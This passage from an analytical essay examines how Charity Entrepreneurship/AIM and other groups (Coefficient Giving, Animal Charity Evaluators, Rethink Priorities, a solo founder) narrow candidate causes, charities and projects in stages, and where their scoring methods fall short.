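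At least one idea from the 2020 shortlist did better later. CE did not recommend minimum welfare standards for imported animal products that year, but in a later animal round, the staff agreed to recommend a ban on low-welfare imports in New Zealand. The first decision could still have been right, because CE may have had stronger candidates in 2020 or learned more in between.

Some evidence from business suggests that early scores can be nearly worthless. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* compared judges' scores in a Nigerian business plan competition with the results three years later. The scores did not correlate with firms' survival, employment, sales or profits. A few facts about the entrepreneur, such as age and ability, had some predictive power, but machine learning did not noticeably improve on simpler methods. CE's task may be easier, because the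 interventions it scores have often been tested in trials. Still, its confidence in quick scores needs better support than its own researchers' experience.

### Inconsistencies in the final models

The deep dives also have problems. In 2026, an outside reader compared eleven of AIM's cost-effectiveness analyses, seven on global health and development and four on animal welfare. One dated from 2022 and the rest from 2024. The reader checked the analyses for consistency with each other, not for correctness, and found that they mostly treated the same quantities in different ways. Morgan Fairless, AIM's research director, replied with help from two senior research managers and largely accepted the criticisms.

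The first concerned the probability that a charity succeeds. AIM's researchers had constructed this figure in three different ways, with values from 0.2 to 1.0. If the benefits are multiplied by this figure, an idea given 1.0 looks five times as cost-effective as the same idea given 0.2. CE once wanted a margin that large over GiveWell's top charities. Some variation is reasonable, since a campaign to change a law is more likely to fail outright than a programme that hands out medicine.

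Fairless was relaxed about changes from year to year because AIM readily changes its models and cares less about comparing ideas across years. He wrote that the analyses give a broad forecast for a charity that does not exist yet, and that readers should not take them literally in the way they might a GiveWell evaluation. He worried more about variation over shorter periods, since AIM compares ideas within a round. AIM now uses 100% for charities that deliver a service directly and a custom figure for those that depend on persuading others. Fairless promised to make the choice more explicit.

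The 100% figure makes some sense because a charity that closes also stops spending. But it doesn't account for a programme that runs as planned and doesn't work, unless the researchers discount the benefits elsewhere.

The natural place for this would be the validity adjustments, the subject of the second criticism. These are discounts for weak studies and for evidence from places unlike the one where the charity would work, much like GiveWell's discount for deworming. AIM's researchers had applied them inconsistently, and in one analysis had set them to zero. Fairless agreed that this was a problem, and explained that each body of evidence had seemed to need its own treatment. He said the criticism had revived an internal debate about standard discounts. He did not promise specific changes, but said AIM wanted to write more guidance and use it in quality checks. This may be the most important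 of the three criticisms for the final choice, because an idea with a missing discount is more likely to rank first.

The third criticism was that researchers often left the template's suggested values unchanged. The most striking case was *Digital Pulmonary Rehabilitation* (Che, 2024), a report on remote treatment for people with lung disease, where 30 of the model's 55 suggested values were still at their defaults. A default may be the best available figure, but a reader can't tell whether the researcher considered it or skipped it. Fairless said AIM would start marking the difference in its notes. Che's report also has a general notice that AIM's reports on ideas it doesn't recommend can be less polished. Polishing those reports less is a sensible way to save time, as long as AIM does the polishing after it decides what to recommend.

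### The charities' record

The charities' results are a better test of the whole process than the consistency of CE's own judgments. Some of the evidence comes from outside evaluators, although much of it is available only through Ambitious Impact (AIM). According to AIM's *Fund the next generation of the world's most effective charities*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project protects a child from lead paint for $1.66. Founders Pledge also rated FEM, which broadcasts radio dramas about family planning in Nigeria, as 22 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. Both charities started in 2020 and work on ideas that CE recommended that year.

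Ansh, founded in 2023, trains hospital staff in India to support skin-to-skin care for premature babies. AIM reports that GiveWell estimated Ansh's cost-effectiveness at 13 times GiveWell's benchmark. According to Coefficient Giving, GiveWell has also granted Ansh nearly $2 million. The grant is stronger evidence than a favourable estimate because GiveWell could have spent the money elsewhere.

These are impressive results for young charities, but AIM chose them as its best examples from a portfolio of more than 50. The optimizer's curse applies to them too, since the highest estimates are likely to include some that are too high. AIM also tells donors that around 20% of charities close within two years, a little below Kagel's figure. Neither the best results nor the closure rate gives the average impact of the charities in between. When CE had launched 23 charities, Giving What We Can, which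 encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, wrote that it knew of no impact-focused evaluator that had directly evaluated CE.

Even a full set of evaluations would not separate the effect of the chosen idea from the effect of the founders' skill. Charity Entrepreneurship considered thousands of applications for its 2020 programme, which produced five charities. Founders selected this way might have done well with many of the ideas CE rejected. They also get training and seed money, and can change the plan. Kagel said that about a quarter of the new organisations depart from AIM's initial guidance by the end of the programme, sometimes with a new explanation of how they will have an impact. If such a charity succeeds, it is unclear how much credit the original research deserves.

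The cleanest comparison would be to give some founders ideas that just missed the cut, but few founders or donors would agree to that. Copies of existing charities are a partial substitute. For example, AIM has launched a second organisation for skin-to-skin care, this time in Nigeria. If different founders succeed with the same idea in different countries, the idea probably deserves much of the credit. A failure in Nigeria would be harder to interpret, because both the team and the setting would be different.

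## Staged narrowing in other charity, cause and project research

Other organisations also narrow their options in stages, but they choose between causes, existing charities or untested projects. Coefficient Giving was narrowing causes this way in 2013, five years before CE's first incubation programme.

### Causes at Coefficient Giving

GiveWell Labs, a project to find promising causes for large donors, later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) defined a cause as roughly a set of problems that involve the same people and require overlapping knowledge. He planned "shallow" investigations of many causes, at about 20 hours each, and deeper ones of a few, at about three months each. The shallow ones covered what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who was already working on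 it.

GiveWell compared causes because its opinions of individual projects were unstable. Karnofsky wrote that when staff didn't know a field, each new piece of information could change their view of a project in it. Staff already knew the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, but they still had to survey the field's other funders to get even a basic sense of Cochrane's situation. This counts against CE's practice of judging projects in a few minutes. CE reduces the problem by working on one cause area at a time and having researchers read about it first.

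GiveWell staff also considered an even shorter first stage of 10 to 12 hours, with two expert conversations. According to the notes in GiveWell's *Research Meeting* (2013), they worried that after so little research they would make arbitrary decisions and be more certain of them than if they had done none. They thought choosing the experts well was the best safeguard. They also considered starting with the causes they knew least about, where two conversations could change their minds most. CE instead gives each idea equal time, so its researchers spend hours even on ideas whose verdict is unlikely to change.

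GiveWell's research stages overlapped. By September 2013 it had published ten shallow investigations and one of medium depth. In *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, Karnofsky (2013) listed seven causes that might get a "deep dive", including criminal justice reform, factory farming and malaria control, although GiveWell had not formally investigated malaria control at either level. GiveWell picked causes partly for what it would learn from them, and expected experience with deep research to improve its shallow research.

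### Why the last stage needed a person

Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, suggested that a deep dive might need a programme officer, someone who works full-time on one cause and gets to know its people, organisations and literature. A report can show that a cause is important and neglected, but a funder must still find projects to fund. Karnofsky had already argued that a cause with no ready projects could still use money, because good projects may appear only after a funder commits to the cause. One reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 2*, is that many opportunities come by referral, and people refer projects to funders they know and whose priorities they understand. A researcher who changes topic after a few months would miss most of these referrals.

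In 2013, staff time was scarcer than money at GiveWell. It could not spare a generalist for this work and had not found a specialist it was ready to hire. In the meantime, it planned to try out consultants and make exploratory grants of around $100,000 with little vetting, partly to learn about each cause. Fifty such grants would cost $5 million, which Karnofsky considered small next to what the main donor, Good Ventures, expected to give. CE has more reason to do its research first, because each of its seed grants also commits founders to years of work.

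Coefficient Giving has since investigated hundreds of causes, according to its *Strategic Cause Selection*. It still begins with expert interviews and background reading. A medium-depth investigation adds a literature review, a possible strategy and sometimes exploratory grants. If enough grants seem to be above its cost-effectiveness standard, Coefficient Giving launches a fund, hires a leader and commits to several years of grants. It will stay out of some areas if it can't find the right leader, so a cause can pass every research stage and still go unfunded.

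Coefficient Giving now gives less weight to tractability, meaning how much progress additional money would bring, because this has proved hard to predict. For example, it supported campaigners for more housing when their cause looked nearly hopeless, and they later won major reforms in New York and California. In a staged process, an unreliable criterion does the most harm in the first round of cuts, when researchers have little other evidence.

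The newest fund had a less orderly start. *Announcing the Generic Drug Repurposing Fund* (Kennedy and Klemin, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, introduced a $135 million fund to find new uses for cheap off-patent medicines. Ray Kennedy, who leads the fund, had worked on the topic at Coefficient Giving since 2023, so the funder had already made grants in the area when its cause prioritisation team studied whether to expand. In *Day in the Life*, Mousa (2026) described asking whether there were so many candidate drugs that extra money would make little difference, and what else the money could do.

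Coefficient Giving has also begun to involve outsiders in the search. In September 2026, *Request for Proposals* (Budiman, 2026) invited other teams to propose new funds in global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving expects to make at least ten early grants of $200,000 to $10 million and at least three larger ones. Each proposal pairs a cause with a team, so the funder can judge both at once.

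### Charities and commissioned reports

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) narrows a list of existing charities to a few that it recommends to donors. Its *Process for Evaluating Charities and Making Recommendations* describes how staff first visit each charity's website to check that it is active and learn roughly what it does. They then choose a small number for full review, favouring charities that work on neglected problems affecting many animals. They also consider how much they would learn from a review, so they usually prefer charities they have not reviewed before. Each member of the evaluation team decides separately which charities to recommend. The team then compares lists and talks until a large majority agrees.

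Charities now do much of the early work themselves. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Apply for Charity Evaluations* describes an application form with a 15-minute part on eligibility and a second part that takes two to ten hours. Applicants need three years of active programmes, at least three paid full-time staff or the equivalent, and main programmes that are no longer experimental. ACE can therefore use a charity's track record as an early signal, whereas CE is judging charities that don't exist yet. In one recent year, 24 eligible charities applied, of which ACE evaluated nine and recommended five.

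Unlike intervention ideas, charities can decline to take part. ACE reports that at least five charities it had good reason to think were high-impact did not apply in 2025, and that only 16% of the eligible charities it invited applied. ACE pays participation grants to charities that cooperate with an evaluation but aren't recommended, which should make applying less risky.

The global health team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities has mostly written reports for a single stage of another organisation's process. Open Philanthropy commissioned 78% of the team's early reports, typically "shallow" ones on a single cause such as high blood pressure or fake medicines. The client sets the questions, often whether a cause is worth funding or worth more research. The team estimates how much harm the problem does and examines who already funds work on it and which interventions look promising.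 The client then decides what happens next.

These reports are called shallow, but an average project took 60% of two researchers' time for five weeks, or about 220 hours at CE's 37-hour week. That is longer than a CE deep dive takes and about eleven times what Karnofsky planned for a shallow investigation. Because the client picks the topics, the researchers can judge a cause well without knowing whether the client's list omits a better one. They can still correct a badly chosen question. For example, when a client wanted to know about philanthropic spending on a cause, the team suggested including other spending because it might affect the decision.

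### A funnel needs a goal

*A Funnel for Cause Candidates* (2021), a post on the blog Measure is unceasing, applied staged narrowing to the whole effective altruism movement. The proposed funnel draws on NASA's technology readiness levels, which run from a theoretical proposal to equipment in use in space. Somebody suggests a cause, others work out concrete interventions, researchers evaluate them, and someone puts them into practice.

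Nobody runs this funnel, so nobody decides which ideas to cut. Its purpose is to show where ideas get stuck. If people propose many causes but rarely develop them, evaluators will have only a few to choose from, and the best of those will probably be worse than the best of a larger set. According to *Measure is unceasing*, the middle stages could come in either order, since a cause might look valuable before anyone knows what to do about it.

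One reader objected that many causes do not lend themselves to founding a charity. For example, a better estimate of how donors should weigh giving now against giving later may require an economics PhD rather than a new organisation. If the funnel screens out such a cause, people may wrongly conclude that it is unimportant. Another commenter replied that a ranking makes sense only for a specific goal, which for this funnel would be to find ideas that could support a whole non-profit. The objector accepted this as long as the scope was clear.

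The author instead widened the last stage to include independent research and new programmes at existing organisations. That meets the objection but makes ranking harder, because the list grows and the author has to compare a PhD with a charity. CE avoids this by asking only whether someone should found a charity.

The same objector raised the harder problem that comparing helping people now with protecting people in the distant future depends on moral and philosophical questions, and a person's answers could eliminate half the list before any cost-effectiveness analysis. Most research organisations avoid the problem by working within one kind of cause, as ACE does with animals. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews instead of ranking every cause on one scale.

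### One person choosing a project

The founder of a non-profit that supports the AI safety field used an adapted version of CE's method to choose what to found and published the steps as a guide. The founder collected about 85 ideas and scored them in a WFM. The guide suggests spending one to four minutes on each idea, and the criteria can include motivation and personal fit. The top ten ideas then got four to six hours of research each, and the top three got another 15 to 20 hours each. The process took roughly 90 to 125 hours, little more than the time for a single full report in CE's 2020 plan.

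Personal fit is a sensible criterion here because, unlike at CE, the researcher will also run the project. But a researcher working alone has no other ratings to average out their errors. Suppose three people rate each of the 300 ideas in the earlier example, and each person's scores correlate at 0.5 with true value. If their errors are unrelated, their average score correlates at 0.71, and the best idea's chance of reaching the top 30 rises from 57% with one rater to about 85%. If all three share half of the error variance, the chance is only about two thirds.

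The founder asked four people with relevant knowledge to check the work, but they reviewed only the top 30 ideas. They could move one of those into the top ten, but could not reconsider an idea ranked 50th. They also saw the founder's ratings, which may have influenced theirs. The guide suggests having others rate ideas independently to avoid this, and its author would work with a small group next time.

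### Projects on existential risk from AI

In 2023, a team at Rethink Priorities ran a similar search, looking for projects it could start to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. It soon focused on risk from AI. It gathered about 300 ideas, 80% of them from outside the team. Three researchers scored each idea in a WFM, spending about two minutes on it. The criteria listed in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* include impact, cost, the risk of doing harm and how easily someone could test the idea on a small scale. One or two experts in each field commented on the top ideas, and a researcher then spent about half an hour on each of the best 30.

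The team published 20 of the ideas and estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of study. It described its impact scores as "basically just a guess", because such projects rarely have the kind of empirical studies that CE can consult. It also scored the impact a project would have if its founders did unusually well, because it thought most of the expected benefit comes from a few great successes.

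Ben Snodin, who led the team, reviewed the results in December 2023. The team had seriously considered 19 ideas, looked for founders for four and found one founding team, which was due to start in January. It had also run an AI advocacy project itself. Excluding that project, the work took about two and a half years of staff time. The team then moved away from incubation, mainly because funding was scarce, strong founders were hard to find and AI projects were especially hard for a team of generalists to start. Snodin expected funding to improve within a year or two. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* was inviting founders to start AI safety initiatives.

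Snodin also came to think that the systematic WFM was not the best choice. The raters understood little about what the projects involved, and as Snodin remembered it, their scores did not differ much from their first intuitions. The team also found at least one area much more crowded than a fairly thorough first look had suggested. Snodin would have preferred to learn the views of people at the centre of the field, or to build knowledge and contacts in one part of it before considering projects. People at the centre know what others have tried and who could do the work, and Snodin thought this outweighed the risk of bias and groupthink. Snodin called this a "hot take", and the team never tested the alternative.

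Scores from outsiders can still help. People at the centre of a small field read the same papers and talk to each other, so ten of them may share one mistake. Some also work on, or fund, the projects being scored. An outsider who scores every idea on the same criteria may keep one that they all dismiss, but the outsider needs to know enough to judge the ideas. If spending two minutes on each idea mostly records first impressions, it offers little protection against groupthink. A better check would be for insiders and outsiders to score the whole list separately, then study the ideas on which they disagree most. At Rethink Priorities, the experts saw only the top ideas, so they had little chance to bring back one that the raters had undervalued.

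Many of the projects also turned out to need an existing organisation, rather than a new one, to take them on. This is another form of the objection to the cause funnel. A team that wants to found organisations could check at the first cut whether each idea needs a new organisation, which often takes less expertise than estimating the idea's impact.

Staged narrowing works best when the options are similar enough to be judged by the same questions and everyone knows what the selected options will be used for. Even then, it depends on finding useful evidence quickly. Half an hour is enough to find a randomised trial of a health intervention, if there is one, but for most AI-risk projects, half an hour of research produces only a more considered guess. In such fields, it probably makes sense to keep more ideas at each stage, or to spend the money on a specialist or a few small trial grants.
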